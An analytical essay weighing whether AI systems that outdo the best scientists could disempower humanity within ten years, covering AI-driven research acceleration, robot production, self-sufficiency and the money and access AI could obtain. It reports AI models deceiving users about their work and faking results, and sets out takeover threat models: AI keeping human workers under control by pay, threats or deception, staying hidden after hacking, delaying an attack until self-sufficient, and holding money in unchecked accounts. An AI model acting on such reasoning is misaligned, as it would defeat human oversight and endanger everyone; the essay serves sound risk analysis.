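The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of work. Claude investigated how staff did each kind, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

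Claude rated its own share of the work, so the ratings may be too generous. If they are too generous by a consistent amount, the 26% is more doubtful than the rise from under 1%. The percentage also counts kinds of work, so the remaining 74% might include most of the decisions that matter.

*Research acceleration* (2026), a September post from OpenAI, describes a similar division of labour. It announces that the company has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

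AI also seems to be getting better at judgement. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But the comparison may overstate Claude's judgement, because people are most likely to choose badly at difficult points.

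Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but he doubts that it needs much originality to automate its own development. In *Automating AI Research*, he argues that the field advances mostly by making a working system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already very good at some of this work. On a test of speeding up the training of a small language model, one Claude model achieved a 2.9-fold improvement in May 2025, and another achieved a 52-fold improvement in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to get a fourfold improvement. On another test, of turning small raw models into useful assistants, the best AI systems still scored only about half as well as human teams.

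The strongest evidence that all this speeds up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate mentioned earlier that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The central figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

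AI has not reached the threshold in AI research either, though it is closer there than in any laboratory science. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

The public may not learn immediately when the ten years begin. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's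 early-warning threshold for automated research.

### The software feedback loop

Once AI can do AI research, it can improve AI software, and the improved systems can do the next round of research faster or better. This software feedback loop needs no new chips, because a more efficient program gets more work out of the chips a company already has. But because of the diminishing returns that Thorstad describes, the loop speeds up only if AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

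The number r describes this contest. It is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research ever done on the subject) doubles. Doubling the total research makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, and that software twice as efficient does research twice as fast. To double efficiency once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The AI doing it also works twice as fast as before. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

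time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, each later doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before. The second takes a little over five months and the tenth a little over two. An endless series of these doublings would take only 4.6 years in total, so the model implies infinite efficiency by then. Real software cannot become infinitely efficient, and at some point researchers would run out of improvements to find, r would fall and progress would slow.

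With r = 0.7 and the same six-month first doubling, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so there is no explosion. But software efficiency still doubles nearly seven times in ten years, a roughly hundredfold gain. If the first doubling took a year, the gain would still be about 33-fold. The ten-year claim therefore does not require r to be above 1.

The two cases would also be hard to tell apart at first. After one year, software would be 4.4 times as efficient with r = 1.2 and 3.4 times with r = 0.7. After three years, it would be about 590 times as efficient with r = 1.2 and 14 times with r = 0.7. Anyone who waited to see whether progress was exploding before deciding what to do might find out rather late.

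### What r might be

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, took 1.2 as their central estimate of r and considered values from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling took six months, software would reach the model's limits in about fifteen months at r = 3.6, but would become only about eleven times as efficient in ten years at r = 0.4.

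The number is hard to estimate. Nobody has measured it in an experiment, and AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so it is difficult to tell how much of the past improvement came from each. Research also may not stay as productive as it has been. Given this uncertainty, a central estimate of 1.2 favours an explosion only slightly.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) returns to the subject after METR's report on Anthropic. He breaks the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. He now thinks better models add much more labour than he used to believe, and he is a little more optimistic about how much progress each unit of research brings. His view of whether extra labour can produce more research without extra compute changed only slightly,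 and he does not give a new estimate of r. He thinks an explosion is more likely than before, but that it "could go either way".

Cotra (2026) is more alarmed, and says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that simply extrapolating the current acceleration points to superintelligence within a year, if each speed-up causes the next. That condition is very uncertain. METR measured about one year of faster progress at one company, which is too little to show whether the acceleration is itself accelerating.

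Even without an explosion, Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast. If so, the ten years after the threshold would bring as much progress as twenty to thirty years at the old pace.

### Experiments need compute

The calculations above assume that software twice as efficient does research twice as fast. But AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. A million brilliant researchers with only enough compute for a hundred experiments a week would spend most of their time waiting for results or deciding which experiments to run.

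How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, research can keep growing as labour grows, even with a fixed amount of compute, but if it is below 1, fixed compute limits how far research can grow, however much labour is added. At zero, extra labour is useless without more compute, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without more wheels.

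Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline specification gave 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute quite easily. The estimate fell to about zero, which means that labour can barely replace compute, when they made the reasonable assumption that researchers learn mainly from experiments close to the size of the leading models. Those models keep growing, so the same stock of chips can run fewer and fewer such experiments.

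The table shows how much this could affect the gain in software efficiency after ten years, if hardware is fixed and the first doubling takes six months. In the middle column, research output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling the labour yields about 41% more research.

| | Compute never holds research back | Labour and compute matter equally | Compute alone sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
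| r = 1.2 | Reaches its limits in 4.6 years | About 240-fold | About 29-fold |
| r = 0.7 | About 125-fold | About 24-fold | About 12-fold |

If labour and compute matter equally, r = 1.2 is no longer enough for an explosion. The compute objection is therefore a strong argument against a takeover within months, but a weaker one against the ten-year claim, because even in the worst case software becomes about twelve times as efficient. That figure could be too optimistic, since a severe shortage of compute might also slow the first doubling. But the table assumes that nobody buys more chips for ten years, and companies are currently buying them as fast as they can.

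METR's estimate offers some evidence on which column is right. Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress without faster growth in compute, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute matter equally, the labour needed rises with the square of that speedup, to four to nine times as much. Researchers need still more labour as they use up the easy ideas, so she guesses about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as productive.

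The match gives some support to the middle column, but people are not very good at judging their own productivity, and Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. The evidence counts more clearly against the column in which compute alone sets the pace, because AI's help could not have sped up progress much if extra labour were useless without extra compute. Davidson agrees that METR's findings rule out the strongest version of the compute objection, provided that AI caused most of the acceleration.

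A shortage could still appear later. Researchers might find ways to use each chip better if labour grew tenfold, but have few left to find if it grew a thousandfold. Davidson also mentions that some improvements may work only in very large models, so finding them would require ever larger training runs. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, which covers only one of the ten years in the claim.

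### What more efficient software would buy

With a hundredfold gain in efficiency, a computer can do the same work with a hundredth of the processing. A company could use the gain to run more copies, so the two million that today's hardware might support would become 200 million, more than half of Karnofsky's original figure. Or it could train a better model, and the gain would then be equal to about four and a half years of the growth in training compute that Nesov projects.

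Neither use makes AI a hundred times as capable of achieving its goals in the world. A program that proves theorems with a hundredth of the compute still proves the same theorems. A model trained with a hundred times the effective compute would presumably be better at most things, but nobody knows how much better it would be at running a factory or negotiating with a government. METR's estimate of faster progress covers benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely those scores track ability in the wider world.

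The claim assumes AI that beats the best scientists, which removes some of this doubt because such AI would already have the judgement that research requires. But it might still have little experience of managing people or outwitting opponents.

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that could advance technology by a century in a single year if it had its own laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that this would happen within two years, a 50% chance within ten, and a 75% chance within fifty. Matching the best scientists is a higher bar than doing most office jobs, so the wait starting from that higher bar would probably be shorter.

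Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his thinking, because nobody knows what happens when there is far more talent than compute. He also suggests that even a very intelligent AI might struggle to advance technology quickly. New inventions usually come from large numbers of people tinkering with earlier ones, so a century's worth of progress may require each generation of machines to spread before anyone can work out the next. But he notes that the pace has already risen enormously, with people discovering more technology between 2025 and 2026 than in the century after 4100 BC.

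## Whether AI systems could keep running without people

However quickly AI improves, it runs on machines that people power, cool, repair and replace. AI systems that took control of the world would have to keep those people working or do the jobs themselves. People who doubt the ten-year claim can reasonably ask how AI systems would manage either.

### What AI runs on

A data centre, a building full of computers, needs a constant supply of electricity. Most have diesel generators that can run them for a day or so during a power cut. After that they need the grid, which depends on operators to match supply to demand from minute to minute, and on power stations that need crews and, in many cases, fuel deliveries. Some stations would run unattended for a while, but their failures would probably bring down much of the grid.

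Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Pumps and fans remove it, and if they stop, the chips have to shut down within minutes. Pumps leak, filters clog and power supplies burn out, so technicians have to keep replacing parts, which come from factories that have their own suppliers.

Chips also wear out, and AI Impacts puts the lifetime of the specialised chips that run AI at about five to seven years. To make new ones, miners dig up very pure quartz, factories turn it into thin silicon discs called wafers, and lithography machines print circuits on the wafers. Each step has only a few main suppliers, scattered around the world. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Trucks, ships and aircraft carry materials between the steps, and they need fuel, roads and ports.

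Much of the knowledge involved isn't written down. An engineer may have learned from an older colleague which setting stops a particular machine from spoiling wafers. AI Impacts points out that other organisations have found this kind of expertise hard to copy.

### Killing the people who do the work

Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. It argues that "murdering all humans is suicide" for an AI that still depends on people, because if everyone died tomorrow, nobody would run the power stations or make new chips, and the AI would soon stop running.

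A clever enough AI might work out how to do all these jobs, but AI Impacts argues that it would need practice to be confident that it could do them, and that people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. Giving robots perfect hands would not remove the need for practice, since most people have good hands and still take years to learn a trade.

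If AI systems need people to keep them running, an AI with long-term plans has a strong reason to wait before killing everyone. This is a good argument against a sudden massacre by such an AI, but a weaker one against the ten-year claim, which is about what AI systems could do. An AI that killed everyone and then broke down would still have permanently disempowered humanity.

Losing chips might also matter less than losing electricity. If half of the working chips failed every six years, nearly a third would still work after ten, and more efficient software could make up for the loss. But if the grid failed within days, an AI would have no time to adapt.

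Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks an AI could get around even that. He imagines that everyone suddenly dies, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip powered by a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots search houses and data centres for more chips and panels, and each new pair can run another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap and repair one another. Solar panels can last thirty years, and Byrnes thinks chips could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. The robots would not have to be good, since students have built fingerless machines for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal under remote control.

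Byrnes accepts that the AI would take a long time to make its own chips, but thinks it would have that time because nobody would be left to stop it. It could also use simpler methods than today's industry, which has worked to make chips cheap rather than easy to make. For instance, electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits with a beam of electrons, is far too slow to compete commercially, but the machines are much easier to build, and an AI could fill warehouses with millions of them.

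A critic answered that robots and solar panels depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Power stations would break down, and the grid might collapse within days. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need the grid. The critic then agreed that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

The critic was probably right to concede the point about the solar panel, but it is harder to accept that a single chip would be enough. On Nesov's figures, one data-centre chip is easily fast enough to run a leading 2026 model at human speed, but it lacks the memory to hold it. Byrnes expects future AI to need much less hardware. If he is wrong, the robots would have to find and power a whole rack of matching chips, which is a much bigger job than rewiring a rooftop solar panel. His scenario also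 requires everybody to be dead, since a few survivors with hammers could end it early on.

An AI could attack people before it had a working chip factory if it had enough robots and power to last until it could build one. It could also divert electricity and fuel that people no longer used. Preparing for longer would improve its chances, but would also give people more time to discover its plans or build a rival.

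### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. An AI that had finished preparing would meet this definition. In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

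The definition requires more than skill. AI might be able to run a power station, but if people had kept that job, there might be no robots in the building when they were needed. But Cotra thinks chip makers and AI companies will race to automate as soon as they can, and that regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks will delay them by no more than a couple of years.

A population of AI systems running without people would have to repair and replace everything it ran on. At first it could multiply by making its software more efficient, but eventually it would need to mine quartz, make chips, and build power stations. Over longer periods it would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with its own pollution, and protect itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

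Cotra later described three milestones on the way to full automation in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. An industry reaches *adequacy* when its machines could produce something, however little, with no people. Farming has not reached adequacy. Tractors have made farmers vastly more productive, but if every farmer stopped work, output would fall to zero. An industry reaches *parity* when losing the AI would slow it down more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when it would produce more without the people. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human who teams up with a chess engine can only make it play worse.

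Cotra applies these milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from power plants to chips. She expects AI research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI could learn mining or electrical engineering from far less data than today's models need. She thinks automating production would then mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

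Production supremacy is a much higher bar than bare self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks it would require machines so skilled that people would be worse than useless at practically any physical task with a measurable result. She also thinks every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. If she is right about what production supremacy involves, AI systems would be able to disempower humanity by the time they reached it. The disagreement is over whether building and deploying the robots would take a few years or half a century.

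### Cotra and Lee on how long it would take

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Asterisk, 2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated when AI could become self-sufficient. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it happens within twenty years, and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

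Cotra and Lee disagree less about AI's intelligence than about robots' bodies. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because the AI controlling them is poor, which she thinks was also true of self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, while this kind of task is much harder for robots than dancing.

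*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives Cotra some support. Damon Binder, a physicist at the foundation Coefficient Giving, points out that people have long done skilled work through crude machines. Operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with two rigid, cable-operated hooks. If people can do so much with hooks, robots are probably held back by poor control rather than crude hands. But a person with a hook often has another hand, and can see and feel what the rest of the body is doing.

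Robot control is improving. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. General-purpose language models can also control robots, though not yet reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested such models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

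A 96% success rate is impressive for a demonstration, but a robot that handled one part a minute would make about nineteen mistakes in an eight-hour shift. Unless it could notice and correct them, somebody would have to stand nearby. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* (2026) reports a 98% success rate for a Xiaomi robot fitting screws in a car factory, which would still mean nine or ten mistakes a shift at the same pace. Lee remembers that about ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

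Lee also worries about robots breaking down. Six years ago he wrote that small delivery robots, basically boxes on wheels, seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked fine, but they still haven't done so. He suspects the reasons are repairs, the need for human helpers, and thin profits. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor can't replace a human body, which can work for thirty years.

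A robot may not have to last long to pay for itself. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would cover its price in six weeks. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, says that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, according to the German research institute MERICS. At that rate the robot would need twelve weeks, plus enough time to pay for its electricity, repairs and AI. So a robot that wore out in a year could still be a bargain.

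Lee and Cotra disagree more about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI to do many of these jobs because it is profitable, and that AI will be much better at working out unfamiliar jobs by reading, experimenting and making mistakes.

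AI that had passed the threshold would be well placed to do this. In Lee's thought experiment, the experts are also gone before anyone can question them, whereas an AI could work beside them for years. But some chips take months to manufacture, so even a brilliant learner would have to wait to find out whether a new setting had worked.

Lee doubts that companies have much reason to automate chip factories completely, because replacing a few thousand workers would save wages but might not produce many more chips. Cotra replies that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips, can supply. If AI could do the work, companies could build more factories without waiting for experienced staff. Lee agrees that this would be profitable and that companies will try it.

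But further automation may stop being profitable while people are still needed. Lee expects companies to use cheap, specialised robots for 95% to 99% of a job and pay somebody to do the rest, such as carrying a box of parts to the machine. This would make almost as much money as full automation, and it would leave AI dependent on people. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will eventually do the remaining tasks, much as language models learned to write essays, answer questions and program at around the same time. This seems to be their most important disagreement, because AI can't be self-sufficient until the last 1% is automated, and customers may never pay for that.

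### How long to build 100 million robots?

Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, reliable humanoids. The industry is far below that scale but growing quickly. Counterpoint Research reported 16,000 installations in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*). According to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, and expects more than 50,000 for the whole year.

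If manufacturers make 50,000 in 2026 and double their output every year, then

total built after n years = 50,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

and the total passes 100 million after about eleven years. The table compares this with other rates of growth and counts 2026 as the first year.

| Growth in output | Years until the total reaches 100 million |
|---|---|
| About 80% a year | 13 |
| Doubling every year | 11 |
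| Tripling every year | 8 |
| Doubling every six months | 6 |

Humanoid robot output roughly tripled in 2026. The lowest forecast growth rate comes from the market research firm IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), which forecast that manufacturers would ship more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030. IDC described this as growth of nearly 95% a year, but output in 2026 has been so high that it would now have to grow by only about 80% a year to reach that total.

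Estimates of the starting figure vary. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, reported a Chinese industry group's count for the first half of the year that was almost twice Counterpoint's count for the whole world. TrendForce expected Chinese factories alone to make more than 100,000 in 2026. But even if the true figure is twice as high, yearly doubling reaches 100 million only one year sooner.

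Durability can matter more. If robots lasted one year and output doubled every year, only about half of those ever built would still be working, so reaching 100 million in service would take one year longer than if robots never wore out. If they lasted a week and nobody could repair them, it would take about six years longer.

The ten years in the claim also start later than the table does. Suppose AI matched the best scientists at the end of 2030. With yearly doubling, manufacturers would already have built about 1.5 million humanoids, and they would reach 100 million six years later. Even with growth of 80% a year, reaching 100 million would take about eight years.

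This assumes that output keeps growing at the same rate until it is hundreds or thousands of times as high, so it should not be treated as a forecast. With yearly doubling, factories would make about 51 million humanoids in the eleventh year. That is physically plausible, because the world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year and a car needs far more material. But output can only grow that much if there is demand for the robots. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) found that over 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year went into entertainment, research and collecting training data. Only 18%, or about 4,000, went to factories and warehouses. Robots used for entertainment count towards the total but don't make AI any less dependent on people.

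Counting only humanoids leaves out most robots, however. China made 12,800 humanoids and 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to MERICS. Most of the industrial robots are bolted to the floor and do one job. They could do much of the work in an automated economy, but other machines would still have to replace the people who load and repair them. Lee therefore watches the number of humanoids. If it rises fast, even while their hands are still clumsy, he will take that as a sign that he was wrong.

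### An industrial explosion

Those growth rates describe an industry in which people build the robots. Growth might become much faster once robots could build more robots, along with the factories and power stations they needed. Economists and AI researchers call this an industrial explosion.

Binder estimates its speed with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The US government's tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the machines and buildings each one uses. Binder then uses a method devised by von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made.

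As a simplified example, suppose machines worth $100 could make $70 worth of similar machines in a year, after allowing for materials and wear, and each new machine started work at once. The stock would double about every year. Binder gets roughly the same answer for the actual tables if robots replace all the workers. Even allowing for construction time, the economy would double in well under two years. The economy grows far more slowly today because extra factories are no use without extra workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce.

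Binder expects the explosion to start slowly, with total output taking several years to double, because there are few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that the economy would double in about five years if 13% of it went into the automated sector, and in about twelve if only 0.1% did. The second case takes about seven years longer because the automated sector, with 130 times less investment, needs about seven more doublings of roughly a year each to reach the same size.

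*The Industrial Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that growth will speed up as manufacturers gain experience. It estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three took a year each, going from 50,000 robots to 100 million would take about five and a half years, compared with eleven at a constant growth rate. One reader replied that solar-powered factories could not double as fast as Forethought's most extreme estimate allows, because a factory must first collect the energy needed to build another. Binder thinks an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double about every two years rather than every year.

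Other economists, such as Jones and Tonetti (2026), are more cautious. They argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that "weak links" would limit the explosion. When production needs many different tasks, the ones that machines do badly limit total output, however well machines do the others. Binder replies that people freed from the automated tasks could do the ones machines do badly. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers.

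That reply works for growth, but not for self-sufficiency. An economy in which people did one task in twenty could be twenty times as large as today's and still stop if all the people died. Binder expects somebody to have automated the last tasks by then, which may be right, but his tables can't show it. He also assumes that AI can do all the work people can do, including physical work, at a competitive price. AI could outdo the best scientists before it could do physical work such as plumbing competently and cheaply.

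Still, an industrial explosion would make the ten-year claim more plausible even without full automation. AI systems that ran most of a much larger economy would control far more factories, vehicles and weapons than they do today, and would need proportionally fewer people.

### Control while people still do the work

AI systems could be in charge without being self-sufficient. Rulers have long depended on other people to grow food and mend roads. In the early twentieth century, about a thousand senior British officials governed roughly 300 million people in India, and they could not have fed themselves without Indian labour. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work. The systems might pay these workers, threaten them, or deceive them about whom they were working for. They might also have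 the workers build the robots that would eventually replace them.

Lee accepts a version of this. He can imagine a society in which AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces that tell them what to do. He thinks such a society could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he doesn't think people would put up with it, and he hopes they wouldn't.

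Lee's fifty-year estimate is less of an obstacle to the ten-year claim than it seems, because it is for AI that needs no people at all. Even if AI with human helpers could arrive ten or more years earlier, that could still be too late for the claim, but Lee gave no date for it.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep running. Even 50 million would be only about 1% of the world's working-age population, though those workers would need farmers, doctors and teachers of their own. She wants somebody to map the whole supply chain, count the people and machines at each step, and track how the number of people changes. That number matters because once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of willing or frightened helpers might be enough.

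Lee doesn't expect the number to fall that far while people are still needed at all, because the jobs that robots can't do are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile, and somebody else has to climb the telephone pole in Ohio. He thinks a society run by AI would need tens of millions of people. AI Impacts similarly argues that an AI would find it much harder to win over or enslave everyone with the relevant skills than to persuade a small group it had chosen.

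The AI might not have to persuade most of them, though. The crew of a power station supplies hospitals, water pumps and their own homes as well as data centres, so they would have good reasons to keep going to work even if they hated whoever was in charge. Many might not know that anything had changed. The people who make AI chips, however, could stop work without cutting off their own town's electricity. If they all walked out, the AI would keep running on the chips it had, but on AI Impacts' figures it would have only five to seven years to replace the workers or bring them back.

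## What access and resources AI systems could get

AI systems that needed people to keep the power on would have to pay, persuade or deceive them, which would take money, accounts and computers. People will provide a lot of this because doing so is useful or profitable, and AI systems might get more by hacking. People can withdraw access they have granted if they notice a problem in time. Access gained by hacking doesn't depend on permission, but the AI systems would have to stay hidden to keep it.

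Whether the ten-year claim is true depends on how much an AI system could do before people reacted. It makes little difference how the system got control of a bank account or a factory.

### What people already hand over

In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that the agents can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. In December the company opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month.

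OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot, an AI agent, that notices the price of its owner's new television has dropped by $300. It checks whether the shop will match the lower price, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Requiring approval limits what the agent can do, but an owner who has approved many requests in a row may stop reading them.

Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, so Meta will earn more if people let Muse spend more. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half. If each of them let Muse spend $100 without asking, the agents would together control more than $1 billion. No single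 agent could do much with $100, though, and Meta could switch them all off.

Companies sometimes hold a model back. OpenAI announced the day before it launched Dots that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done.

AI systems' access inside AI companies probably matters more than their access to people's shopping accounts. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes that figure from a securities filing by Anthropic. In the filing, Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Nobody can read 45 times as much code with the same care, so people probably check much of it lightly or leave the checking to other AI systems.

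Claude changes Anthropic's software every day as part of its job, while an outsider would have to break in to do so. Anthropic can still limit what Claude adds by testing the code and restricting which files each agent may touch. Hospitals and banks may well be much slower to grant this kind of access, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but AI companies' computers are among the most useful ones an AI could control.

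### Could AI pay its own way?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best public test of whether AI can earn money. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had already done them for clients, including floor plans, animations, computer games and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633. An AI agent gets the freelancer's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. An agent's score is the share of projects on which it does at least as well as the freelancer.

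In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Many agents failed for basic reasons, such as delivering a corrupted file or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Scores have risen quickly since then, according to figures from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Agent or model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
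|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

The rise is due partly to better models and partly to the extra resources agents were given in testing. By the time the Center for AI Safety tested Fable 5, it was giving each agent up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. But an AI system trying to earn money could use the same resources.

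These figures allow a rough estimate of whether an AI freelancer could cover its costs. The Center capped the cost of running Fable 5 at $150 per project. At the average price of $633, an agent that spent all $150 would have to succeed on 24% of projects to break even. At that level of spending, Fable 5 would have lost money, but a model that succeeded on 41.3% of projects would bring in an average of $261 per project before costs.

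That assumes AI does as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. It did worse on expensive ones in 2025, when Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the total fees. If Fable 5.2 had the same weakness, it would earn about $125 per project and lose money if it spent the full $150. So AI seems close to being able to pay for itself by freelancing, and an agent could turn down the jobs it would do badly if it could identify them.

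AI systems may find it hard to judge their own work. The Center built an AI judge and tuned it until it agreed with people's overall score for older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human judges had given it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and anyone who opened its 3D model could see that the two didn't match. An AI system managing other AI systems would have the same trouble knowing which work was good enough to sell.

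The index also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Real freelancers also have to win each job, and a client who rejected more than half of someone's work would probably not hire them again. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

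An AI that had overtaken the best scientists would presumably be much better at freelance work than today's AI, and it could earn far more from inventions than from jobs like drawing floor plans. Keeping the money would be harder than earning it. Today, whatever an AI agent earns belongs to the person or company running it, so an AI with goals of its own would need someone to hold the money for it, or an account that nobody checked.

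### Persuading people

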